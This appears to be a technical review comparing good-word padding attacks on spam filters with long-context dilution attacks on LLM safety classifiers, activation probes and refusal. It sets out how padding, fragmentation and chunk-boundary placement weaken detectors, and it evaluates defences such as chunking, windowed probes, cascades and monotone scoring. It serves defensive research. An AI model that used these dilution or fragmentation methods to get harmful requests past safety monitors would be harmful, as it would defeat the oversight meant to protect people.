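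In the same study, Chen and colleagues ran a control that most work on long prompts lacks. They filled each length with copies of the harmful text, which made the input just as long without diluting the harmful text. The share caught then fell from 85% to 68%. If the two effects add up, length alone lowered the share by about 18 percentage points and dilution lowered it by another 33.

In six of the classifiers, the attention on the harmful text when the classifier gave its verdict fell by a factor of three to five as the total length grew 128-fold. Attention would have fallen much further if it had been spread evenly over all the tokens, so the classifiers did give the harmful tokens extra weight, but not enough. The gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also narrowed. In the control with repeated harmful text, attention on that text didn't fall.

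They also intervened, which makes a causal reading more plausible. When they let the classifiers attend only to the harmful text, the share caught rose from 48% to 70%. When they kept an equally long piece of the Wikipedia text instead, it fell to 24%, so a shorter input doesn't help unless it contains the harmful text. They then increased selected heads' attention to the harmful text, which Zhao and colleagues had not done for refusal. An eightfold increase raised the share caught by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change in random heads had almost no effect. The gain is small compared with the overall loss, so those heads can explain only part of that loss.

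Differences between the studies may explain why longer inputs weakened Chen and colleagues' classifiers when 16,000 tokens of padding hardly affected Li and colleagues' judges. Li and colleagues used mostly large general-purpose models and flagrant requests. Chen and colleagues' classifiers are much smaller, and developers train such classifiers almost entirely on short texts. The harmful texts in their study also included harder cases, of which the classifiers missed a quarter even at 250 words. How much the classifiers weakened varied widely. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of harmful texts caught fell from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and from 86% to almost zero for WildGuard-7B.

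The classifiers received the whole harmful text, but harmless text outweighed it, as innocent words outweigh "mortgage" in a spam filter. Unlike in spam filtering, the harmless text didn't have to be special. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the six classifiers with ordinary chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia articles as padding, the share caught fell by 41, 35 and 33 percentage points respectively. In Lowd and Meek's spam tests, random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, and the most common English words did little to disguise it.

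An attacker who relies on dilution has less to learn than a spammer but needs much more text. A few dozen well-chosen words could hide a typical spam message from naive Bayes. In the test with Wikipedia padding, the classifiers caught 74% of harmful prompts that made up at least half of the input, and 32% of those that made up less than half a percent. Needing that much text is not much of an obstacle when a chatbot accepts hundreds of thousands of tokens.

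### Distraction, lost ability and unfamiliar input

Long inputs can also weaken refusal in ways unrelated to dilution, and these need different remedies. If the added text distracts the model, texts of the same length but different content should have different effects. Hadeliya and colleagues saw this in GPT-4.1-nano, which carried out harmful tasks best when the padding was unrelated fiction, less well with related encyclopedia articles, worse with random tokens and worst with descriptions of other tasks, which presumably drew the model's attention from the real one. Padding also did more damage when placed after the task than before it. The falling attention ratio in Qwen3-14B also suggests distraction, since the model was working on another problem when the harmful request came up.

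A model may also lose its general ability to handle long inputs, including its ability to refuse. This can have the same cause as dilution. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* attributes a model's failure to find the right document among a very large number to the spreading of attention. Some of the safety classifiers failed in a cruder way. At 32,000 words, WildGuard-7B gave unreadable answers to about 40% of the harmless texts, and Chen and colleagues counted each as an error. But lost ability poorly explains Zhao and colleagues' main result, because their models could still write answers that the judges counted as harmful.

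Finally, a model may fail to refuse because the input looks unlike anything in its safety training. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) examines systems that compress a prompt into a shorter internal form before the main model processes it. Compression substantially reduced refusals of harmful requests, while refusals of harmless ones stayed near zero. The prompts had no added benign text, so dilution can't explain the drop. Very long prompts may be similarly unfamiliar, which could account for some of the 18 percentage points that the classifiers lost when every word of the input was harmful.

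Researchers could run that control on refusal by repeating a harmful request until it is as long as the padded version. If a model refuses the repeated request but answers the padded one, the main reason can't be length or lost ability. They could then tell dilution from distraction by replacing a demanding puzzle with text of the same length that contains no task.

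## Does judging a text piece by piece stop dilution?

Dilution works because a detector scores harmful and harmless text together, so a defender can try per-segment scoring, which scores each part of a text separately and blocks the whole text if any part exceeds the threshold. For example, "Cheap mortgage now!!!" with the two good words that the spammer appended scores 0.5 as one message, below the threshold of 1.0. Scored as two parts, the advertisement still gets 2.5 and the padding gets −2.0, so the filter blocks the message however many good words the spammer puts in the second part.

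Judging a text in parts requires someone to decide where each part begins and ends, and every extra part is another chance to block something harmless.

### Learning from labels on whole messages

People who report spam mark the whole message, so a filter that judges parts has no labelled parts to learn from. Jorgensen and colleagues therefore used multiple-instance learning, a method from drug research. A molecule can take several shapes, and it binds to a target protein if at least one of them fits. Researchers may know that a molecule binds without knowing which shape is responsible. The method trains on sets of items, where a set counts as positive if at least one item in it is positive. In the spam filter, each set is an email and the items are its segments.

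The rule for a whole message follows from the rule for its parts. Let $p_j$ be the probability that segment $j$ is spam, so that the segment is clean with probability $1-p_j$. A message is clean only if every segment is. If the segments are independent, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{spam})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-p_j)$$

Suppose an advertisement has a spam probability of 0.9 and a chatty paragraph below it has one of 0.02. The message's spam probability is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.98, or 0.902. Each further segment multiplies the chance that the message is clean by a number no greater than 1, so adding a segment can never lower the spam probability, whereas every good word lowered it in naive Bayes.

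Jorgensen and colleagues calculated each $p_j$ with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the segment's words into a probability. They chose the weights that best predicted the labels of whole messages. For a legitimate message, this lowers the spam probability of every segment. A spam message needs only one segment with a high spam probability, so training can raise the probability of whichever segment resembles other spam.

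### Where to cut

They tested the method on 36,674 messages from a public collection, sorted by date into eleven batches. They trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. The training mail had no padding. In the test mail, they padded half of the spam with up to 500 words from a list of 1,000 good ones. The table gives each filter's recall, the share of spam it caught, when 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

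| Filter | No padding | 500 good words |
|---|---|---|
| Segments made by grouping words by spam weight | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Segments made by cutting the message in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression on the whole message | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Naive Bayes on the whole message | 0.984 | 0.500 |

These averages understate the attack because half of the spam carried no padding. If the filters kept catching unpadded spam at about the old rate, logistic regression caught roughly 15% of the padded messages and naive Bayes 2%. Cutting messages in half raised the catch rate to 37%, and grouping the words raised it to 89%.

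The benefit came mainly from how Jorgensen and colleagues split messages into segments. Multiple-instance learning added little by itself, since it behaved almost exactly like ordinary logistic regression when they ran it on unsplit messages.

Cutting a message in half works while the padding is short, and measured recall held up until about 50 words were added. If a spammer appends 50 words to a 100-word advertisement, the cut falls after word 75, and the first half is all advertisement. If he appends 500, the cut falls after word 300, and the first half contains the advertisement plus 200 good words. A spammer can also scatter the good words through the advertisement so that they outnumber the spammy ones in both halves. That lowered recall to 0.506, which by the same estimate means the filter caught about 4% of the padded messages.

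The other method ignores where words appear. It scores each word much as SpamBayes does, by how common the word is in spam and in legitimate mail, and sorts the message's words into spam-like, neutral and ham-like groups. Good words end up in the ham-like group wherever the spammer puts them, so scattering them doesn't help him.

The grouping filter did worse than logistic regression on spam without padding, missing 3.7% of it compared with 1.4%. Jorgensen and colleagues also measured how often each filter rated a random spam message as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. By that measure, logistic regression stayed ahead until the padding reached about 40 words, so a provider whose spammers rarely pad their mail would do better not to split messages into pieces.

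The spammer in these tests also had limited knowledge of the filters. Only about a tenth of the words he added were among the 500 features that each filter used. Jorgensen and colleagues then simulated a spammer with perfect knowledge by adding every good word that a filter used to every spam message. Recall fell to 0.057 for logistic regression, 0.416 for the filter that split messages into halves and 0.743 for the one that grouped words. Almost a quarter of the mail that the grouping filter blocked was now legitimate, and the researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

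Good words hurt the grouping filter even though they never enter the spam-like group. This is probably because a message with hardly any ham-like words is itself a little suspicious, and adding good words removes that suspicion. A version that used only the spam-like group was immune to padding, but it never caught more than 76% of spam.

Grouping words by weight doesn't carry over to language models. A spam filter that ignores word order loses no information when it groups words this way, but the words of a harmful request no longer form a request once they are regrouped. Detectors for language models have to split text by position, which did much worse in this experiment. Halves are an especially poor choice, though, because they grow with the message. With fixed-length segments, more padding creates more segments instead of longer ones, and only padding in the same segment as the harmful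 text can dilute it.

### Short chunks for safety classifiers

Chen and colleagues tried fixed segments on six of the safety classifiers that had weakened badly on long inputs. They cut each text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, classified each chunk separately and flagged the whole text if any chunk was unsafe. They measured F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most harmful texts and is usually right when it flags one. Chunking removed most of the decline with length. On texts of about 32,000 words, the average F1 was 40% without chunks and 78% with chunks of 256 words. On texts of about 250 words, chunking lowered it slightly, from 82.7% to 81.7%.

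The padding in this test was unusually favorable to chunking. Before adding any Wikipedia text, Chen and colleagues ran it through several safety classifiers in short pieces and removed every piece that any of them flagged. The remaining padding was therefore unlikely to set off false alarms, which are the main risk of judging pieces separately. A company can't filter its users' documents this way. Chunking also helped when the padding was chatbot conversations, computer code or Chinese text. In those tests, a version that adjusted the chunk size to the text's length raised F1 by 12 to 24 percentage points.

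They also ran that version on five sets of long texts, and the average score rose by about 22 percentage points. Two classifiers gained 40 points each. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which had started with higher scores, gained 0 and 2 points respectively. Two of the five sets contained only attacks, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100% on them.

Chen and colleagues also tried to counter dilution without cutting the text. In the attention heads that best pick out harmful passages, they divided the scores by a number below 1 before softmax turned them into shares. Take the earlier example of 20 harmful tokens among 200,000 neutral ones, where an advantage of 5 points gave the harmful tokens 1.5% of a head's attention. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the advantage to 10 points, and their share becomes

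$$\frac{20\,e^{10}}{20\,e^{10}+200{,}000}\approx 69\%$$

This raised the average score by about 13 percentage points, less than chunking did, but with close to the original amount of computation. Chunking takes more computation because the classifier has to run on every chunk, but a defender can use it on a classifier whose internals they can't change.

Cutting text at fixed lengths can also split a harmful passage between chunks. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes a test that placed each of 94 harmful passages second in a sequence of four. The other three were harmless news passages of 250 to 350 words, and safeguards could inspect the text in chunks of at most 300 words. If the first news passage is 250 words long, a 300-word chunk contains all of it and only the first 50 words of the harmful passage. Overlapping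 windows reduce this problem. If each window starts halfway through the previous one, any passage up to half a window long fits entirely within at least one window, but the classifier has about twice as many windows to check.

### Windows over a model's activations

An activation probe already produces a score at every token, so it can use very short windows with almost no extra computation. Kramár and colleagues built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared ways of combining these scores. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. For the long tests, they surrounded requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones were built similarly.

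| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by attention | 88% | 0% |
| Highest single token, in a probe trained with attention | 0% | 44% |
| Highest single token, in a 20-head probe trained on such maxima | 0% | 82% |
| Highest average over a 10-token window | 3% | 1.2% |

The plain average missed only 14% of short attacks. Attention made little difference at this length, which is what one would expect from a weighted average whose weights still have to add up to one. Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the last row for further experiments. Its score for a text is

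$$\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ measures how harmful token $j$ appears and $\alpha_j$ is the weight that attention gives it. At most nine other tokens can dilute any one token, whether the input has a thousand tokens or a million.

Unlike the averages, the two single-token probes missed none of the long attacks, but largely because they flagged so many long inputs of any kind. Adding harmless text lowers an average but tends to raise a maximum, because each additional token is another chance of a high score. If the scores of harmless tokens follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 scores will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. Kramár and colleagues had set the thresholds on short prompts, so some of these probes had thresholds that were far too low for long prompts.

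Averaging scores over ten tokens helps because it evens out isolated spikes. If neighbouring scores vary independently, averaging reduces their random variation by a factor of about three, but it barely lowers the score of a harmful passage that scores high for many tokens in a row.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the selected probe did nearly as well when Kramár and colleagues replaced its windows with single-token maxima at test time, flagging 1.9% of the long harmless inputs. The number of heads may matter too. Each head scores the tokens in its own way, and the probe adds up the results. If each head's highest score can come from a different token, 20 moderately high scores from unrelated tokens scattered over a million can together make the probe flag a harmless text. A probe with fewer heads, trained in the same way as the one that flagged 82%, flagged 8%.

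Averaging over the whole text, without windows, can also work if the weights are good enough. An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs, but training it this way took 22 times as much compute.

When Kramár and colleagues had a language model disguise short harmful requests, the selected probe missed 42% of them, compared with 9% of ordinary short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they also tested as a classifier, missed 21% of the disguised requests. They call this way of disguising requests adaptive red teaming, but the language model rewrote each request only once and got no feedback from the probe. An earlier version that revised its attempts after each failure was not much more successful. An attacker who could query the probe might do better. Short windows keep harmless text from hiding the request it surrounds,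 but they don't help when the request itself no longer looks harmful.

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude also uses multiple-instance learning, though they don't call it that. Each training label marks a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to estimate the probability of harm after every token, while the answer is still being written. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would give that paragraph conflicting labels and push the probe towards a probability of 50% on it.

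They first averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, then weighted each position's contribution to the training error by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$. A position that scores +3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. In a harmful exchange, training therefore concentrates on the passage that already looks worst and leaves the innocent opening alone. In a harmless exchange, it concentrates on whatever came closest to a false alarm. Using both the averaging and the weighting stopped more of their recorded jailbreaks than using either alone.

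### The price of a thousand verdicts

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability $q$. If a text has $n$ harmless segments and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of benign segments, which would be an excellent rate for single prompts, a benign text with 1,000 segments has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. This follows from the multiple-instance formula with every $p_j$ equal to 0.001. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole text at 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one segment in 100,000.

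Published classifiers fall far short of that on standard tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a small open classifier designed specifically to reduce false alarms, but the classifier still wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts on seven benchmarks. At that rate, 16 independent segments would give an even chance of a false alarm. However, benchmarks contain many borderline prompts, so the rate on a typical page of a contract or a novel should be much lower.

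Assuming independence is also too pessimistic, because segments of one document resemble each other. A classifier that flags one page of a security manual will probably flag others. In the extreme case, it flags every segment of one document in a thousand and no segments of the rest, so the rate is 0.1% both per segment and per document.

Real texts are somewhere in between, and the clustering means the same people get most of the false alarms. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, 6.7% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about it. Kramár and colleagues accepted this deliberately when they set thresholds. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, much as Graham had done with email, but counted a false alarm on a security question as less bad than a missed attack.

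The result on long inputs is impressive by this standard. An input of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 ten-token windows, even without counting overlapping ones. If the windows were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% for the whole input would mean about one harmless window in seven million crossed the threshold.

### Asking a second classifier

A cascade makes false alarms less harmful, since they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe lets through requests with clearly low scores, flags those with clearly high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model. With about 8% of requests going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that used roughly a fiftieth of Flash's computing had a lower error than Flash alone, although the error bars are wide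 and mostly overlap.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system judges a suspicious exchange by a weighted average of the probe's score and the second classifier's. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and only about one in 110 of these would have ended in a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

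Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores works better than using either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with an outside classifier's scores than two outside classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

A cascade is still vulnerable to dilution if its second stage rereads the entire input. On the long attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%, but the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%. A cascade that used a model like Flash-Lite to confirm every alarm could discard about half of the attacks that a good probe had found. Sending the second stage only the flagged passage and its surroundings would help, if the surroundings contain all the context needed to judge the passage.

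### Harm that no single segment contains

Multiple-instance learning assumes that a text is harmless if every part of it is. Spam mostly fits this assumption because the sales pitch has to be somewhere in the message, but a request to a language model may not fit it. "How do I reset the password on this account?" is innocent by itself, and so is an earlier paragraph that mentions that the account belongs to the writer's ex-wife. Together they amount to a request for help breaking into someone else's account, but neither contains anything for a classifier to flag if it judges them separately.

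Context can also make an alarming passage harmless, and splitting the text removes that context. A fraudulent email quoted in a training course for bank staff looks like any other fraudulent email when a classifier reads it alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* trains its classifier to recognise intent by pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar words. That training helps little if the sentence that reveals the intent falls into another chunk.

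Attackers have exploited this gap. Cunningham and colleagues found that people testing the first Constitutional Classifiers had split harmful requests into fragments that looked harmless and got the model to reassemble them. The prompt classifier read the whole prompt, so this wasn't a failure of per-segment scoring. But if a classifier can miss scattered fragments when it reads them all together, one that reads them separately is unlikely to do better.

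Checking the answer together with the prompt, as the newer classifier does, helps against this. The fragments have to come together at some point for the answer to be useful, and Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often became detectable once the model started to respond. Checking both together took 50% more computing than checking them separately, but the cascade later reduced the amount needed.

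A defender can also classify the whole text as well as its parts. In the version of chunking that chose its own chunk size, Chen and colleagues ran the classifier on the full text first, and on chunks only if it found nothing. This can catch harm that shows only in the whole text, but dilution weakens the whole-text verdict when the text is long. The combination also produces the false alarms of both methods.

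Windows over activations lose less context than chunks of text do. A classifier reading a 256-word chunk has no information about the rest of the document. A ten-token window over a model's activations covers only ten positions, but attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into them. The activations at the question about the password may therefore reflect whose account it is.

How much of that information survives is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on conversations that start benign and become harmful over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of them, three times its miss rate on short attacks. The plain average missed 63%, so windows did help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the conversation as text, missed 14%. The selected probe's training data included only 41 such conversations, so more examples might narrow the gap.

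Splitting a request to get past the classifiers may also leave an attacker with a worse answer, which padding usually doesn't do. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that fragment the question and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. Because the two attacks reduced accuracy by different amounts, Cunningham and colleagues worried that someone could find a third that reduces it less.

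The final system held up well in paid testing. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Paid testers had also found no such method against an earlier version of the cascade, which lacked the probe. Experts outside the programme then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

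## Which evidence is hard for an attacker to dilute?

Splitting a text separates padding from the harmful part, but even the best of Jorgensen and colleagues' filters counted a message's innocent words in its favor. A defender can limit how much those words count, or ignore them. The defender can also use facts outside the text that a sender can't change by adding words.

### Spreading the weight

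Good-word attacks are most efficient when a few innocent words carry a lot of weight. Many training methods discourage this with a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. For a maximum entropy filter, the usual penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$, and a smaller $\sigma^2$ makes the penalty stronger. Squaring favors even weights. If two words always appear together, a weight of −1.0 on one of them adds twice as much to the penalty as −0.5 on each, although both choices give every message the same score.

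Lowd and Meek made this penalty ten times as strong by cutting $\sigma^2$ from 0.1 to 0.01, which at most doubled the padding attackers needed. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, pursued the same aim by keeping the weights as even as possible during training, so that an attacker would have to change many words to change the classification.

Spreading weight evenly across features makes padding harder but doesn't rule it out. SEC-SVM, a detector of malicious Android apps, also limits how much any one feature can count. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a test in which SEC-SVM normally caught 95% of malware, but only 60% when attackers knew its weights and could add features. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) let attackers graft up to 100 pieces of code from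 harmless apps onto each malicious one. Attackers who knew the weights got past SEC-SVM every time.

Globerson and Roweis (2006) thought a general penalty on weights was too blunt, so they instead trained spam filters to withstand the worst possible deletion of features. Suppose an adversary can delete one word from "Cheap mortgage now!!!", which scores 2.5 against a threshold of 1.0. He deletes "mortgage", and the score falls to 1.0, which no longer exceeds the threshold. To withstand this, the filter has to learn from other words in the advertisement as well.

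With legitimate mail, the worst deletion removes the words that look most innocent, so the filter can't rely on a few of them to let a message through. A good-word attacker looks for those same words, which suggests this training should help against padding too. But it prepares the filter for a fixed number of deletions, and a spammer can keep adding mildly innocent words until the score is low enough to pass.

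### A score that cannot fall

A filter can also give no credit at all for innocent words. Its score is then monotone, meaning that adding something to a message may raise the score or leave it unchanged, but never lowers it:

$$x\subseteq x'\;\Longrightarrow\;f(x)\le f(x')$$

Here $x$ is the set of words in a message, $x'$ is the same set with more words added, and $f$ is the filter's score. If $f(x)$ is above the threshold, $f(x')$ is too, so the filter also blocks the padded message. This holds however many words the spammer adds, even if he knows every weight. In a filter that adds up weights, forbidding negative weights is enough to guarantee this. The two good words that lowered the score of "Cheap mortgage now!!!" from 2.5 to 0.5 now have zero weight, so the score stays at 2.5.

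Fleshman and colleagues tested padding on two public collections of email, from 2006 and 2007, assuming the attacker knew the filter's weights. With ordinary logistic regression, the attacker could get every spam message through by adding seven words in the first collection and four in the second. When the researchers allowed no negative weights, padding never worked. But accuracy on unpadded mail fell from 96.5% to 82.6% in the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% in the second, so errors rose about fivefold and twentyfold, respectively.

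Jorgensen and colleagues found a similar tradeoff ten years earlier. They trained logistic regression only on words that indicate spam. Adding good words had no effect on this filter, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam. The version that used all words caught nearly all unpadded spam but only about 15% of spam padded with 500 good words. The restricted filter therefore catches more spam overall only if at least about a third of all spam carries that much padding.

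Ignoring innocent words makes a filter much less accurate, because they are useful evidence when nobody is trying to evade it. A mortgage broker's email to a client contains "mortgage" and "rates", just as spam does. The client's name, a reference to last Tuesday's call and the ordinary language around them distinguish it from spam. A filter that ignores all this must either block the broker's email or let some of the spam through.

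Researchers have studied monotone classifiers mostly on malware, where an attacker can add harmless code to a program but can't easily remove the code that does the damage. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues considered in which direction an attacker could change each kind of feature. They dropped internet addresses, which an attacker can change freely. Windows programs can load the same library in two ways, so the researchers merged the two into one feature that doesn't change when an attacker switches between them. The monotone classifier caught 61.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary one. Some of that difference comes from the discarded features, since the ordinary classifier had about twice as many.

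Herzog and colleagues reduced the price by changing how the detector combines its evidence. Their detector converts every feature of an app into 200 numbers, keeps the highest value of each number across all the features, and adds up the results:

$$f(S)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{200}w_j\,\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

Here $S$ is the set of features, $\phi_j(s)$ is the $j$th number for feature $s$, and $b$ is a constant. Adding features can't lower any maximum, and no $w_j$ is negative, so adding features can't lower the score.

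The defense needs both the maximum and the nonnegative weights. When Herzog and colleagues kept the maximum but allowed negative weights in the last step, an attacker who knew the model evaded it 96.5% of the time. The attacker couldn't lower any maximum but could raise the ones the model had learned to treat as signs of a harmless app. A maximum-based probe on a language model would have the same weakness if a later step treated some of its maxima as signs that the text was harmless.

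The table compares ordinary and monotone versions when nobody is attacking.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam from 2006 (Fleshman and colleagues) | Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam from 2007 (Fleshman and colleagues) | Accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Windows malware (Incer and colleagues) | Share caught at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Android malware (Herzog and colleagues) | F1 | 48.1% | 38.4% |

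The Android detector lost a fifth of its F1, while three older designs lost 23% to 65% when Herzog and colleagues made them monotone. The Android detector still did better on unattacked apps than ten of the twelve earlier detectors they tested.

A defender can use both kinds of classifier. Incer and colleagues flagged a program if either one did, and tightened the thresholds to keep the combined false-positive rate at about 1%. The pair caught 73% of malware without an attack, almost as much as the ordinary classifier alone, and the monotone classifier guaranteed 56% however much an attacker added. Microsoft has used this arrangement in its Defender antivirus service since late 2018. Its monotone models detect less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught.

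### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee assumes that adding content only adds features, which small design choices can make untrue. When Fleshman and colleagues applied their constraint to a neural malware detector, 0.6% of malicious files still got past it. The detector padded short files to a fixed length with a special value, and it had learned to score this padding as slightly malicious. Added bytes replaced some of the padding, which lowered the score. Tang and Li's spam filters had a worse version of this problem because they ignored everything after the first 32 tokens.

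An attacker can also disrupt a filter that scores pairs of neighbouring words. Inserting "blue" into "cheap mortgage" creates two new pairs and removes the one that indicated spam. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) warn against proportions because an attacker who cannot remove a suspicious element from a program can still shrink its share by adding other things. An average over tokens can be diluted in the same way, so restricting a probe's later steps cannot make up for averaging at the start.

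Monotone filters also don't protect against rewording. Fleshman and colleagues saw value in forcing spammers to remove incriminating words because, in 2018, that took more effort than adding innocent ones. Language models have since made rewording easy.

### Evidence outside the message

Evidence of innocence is safe to count if attackers can't produce it. In Incer and colleagues' classifier, a digital signature from a trusted company made a program look less suspicious. The classifier remains monotonic because a malware author can remove a signature but can't easily get Microsoft or Dell to sign his program. The classifier also used a reputation rating from the security company Symantec, which reflected how often other people's computers had run the program. Its decision trees used this rating 415 times, compared with 213 for the next most used feature. This suggests the rating was important,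 but the count doesn't measure how much malware the classifier would miss without it.

Email has its own versions of the signature. SPF lets the owner of an internet domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the recipient's provider can check. DMARC lets the owner tell providers what to do with mail that claims to come from the domain but passes neither check. Adding benign text to a message does not help a spammer pass these checks.

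Authentication proves only which domain is responsible for a message. A spammer can register his own domain and pass every check, so providers also need the domain's reputation, which depends on its sending history and how many recipients complained. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to use all three systems and keep the rate of spam reports below 0.3%. Large senders therefore need evidence from outside the text for reliable delivery, but we can't tell from these rules how much of Gmail's spam detection depends on it.

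Padding also leaves links and sending patterns unchanged. Most spam has to send the reader somewhere, and an innocent paragraph doesn't change the address behind the link. A spammer can vary the padding in every copy, but he still has to send many copies, often from the same few places. To avoid this evidence, he needs new domains or other people's computers, which cost more than adding text.

Such evidence still helps only if good words can't outweigh it. Lowd and Meek's filters used many header features as well as the text, but adding a few dozen good words still got half of the blocked spam through. The spammer hadn't changed the headers, but the filters added the header weights to the same sum as the weight of "mortgage", so good words could offset both. A separate rule that blocks mail from a domain with a terrible record, regardless of the text, doesn't have this weakness.

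Attackers can also gain a good reputation dishonestly. Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated registered businesses to trick certificate authorities into issuing them trusted certificates, which they used to sign malware. This undermines Incer and colleagues' assumption about signatures, and Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates. In email, a spammer who steals an account gets its owner's reputation. Meanwhile, an honest small business with a new domain has no record to show, and if it shares a server with a spammer, it may inherit a bad reputation.

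### Judging the answer

Someone who pads a prompt still wants a usable answer, and the harmful content usually has to appear in that answer, however much benign text the prompt contains. This is a good reason to judge the answer together with the prompt, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. But an attacker can also ask for a long, mostly harmless answer with the dangerous part somewhere inside, which can dilute the evidence for a classifier that averages over the whole answer.

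Recent evidence suggests that harmful answers also depend on a distinct set of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that contribute most to harmful answers and little to ordinary ones. They set 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers under several jailbreaks and mostly kept their general abilities.

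The parameters that Orgad and colleagues found using one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for other kinds, such as hate speech. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the altered models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, so producing harm and recognising it seem to be partly separate abilities.

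This could matter for dilution because padding works by weakening refusal, and a model that has lost part of its ability to write harmful answers depends less on refusing. But in their main tests, Orgad and colleagues forced the model to begin with a compliant answer or disabled its refusal. They didn't surround requests with long harmless text. Further training on harmful examples also largely restored the ability, so the change protects a hosted model better than one whose parameters anyone can download. The altered models also refused more harmless questions about financial advice.

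### Reading harm inside the model

A probe on a model's activations may detect a harmful request even when the model answers it. How much padding weakens this evidence depends partly on where the padding goes. In a model where tokens can't attend to later ones, text added after a request can't change the activations at the request. If a probe scores each token and keeps the highest score, appended text can't lower the result, so the probe is monotone for that kind of padding. Text placed before the request can change those activations, and in Zhao and colleagues' attack the harmless reasoning comes before the request.

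Bosco and Srinivasan's detector gives each prompt a single score, and it kept firing after they appended 256 sentences. They also tested a stronger attack that optimised a string of text against the defence. On Falcon-Mamba, the model without attention, the detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts, but the same attack weakened it on a model with attention. Surviving padding therefore doesn't guarantee much against an attacker who can optimise every token.

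The same detector can also mistake honest users' requests for harmful ones. It flagged nothing in two standard sets of general-knowledge questions, but it flagged 21% of harmless prompts from a collection designed to look harmful. An earlier version flagged 78% of harmless requests placed inside jailbreak templates, because it had learned to recognise the template instead of the request. Adding such examples to its training data, labelled as harmless, reduced that rate to zero. A probe can therefore learn to discount suspicious surroundings, but only after someone has anticipated them and labelled examples.

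### What an account's history adds

An account's history is the closest thing to a sender's reputation. A developer can combine weak signals from many conversations into stronger evidence about the person behind them. Suppose a developer uses Zhang and colleagues' self-assessments, which have a 78% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, and reviews any account with at least five flags in 100 conversations. If errors are independent, about 0.3% of honest users would reach that threshold. A user with ten harmful conversations among the 100 would reach it about 99% of the time.

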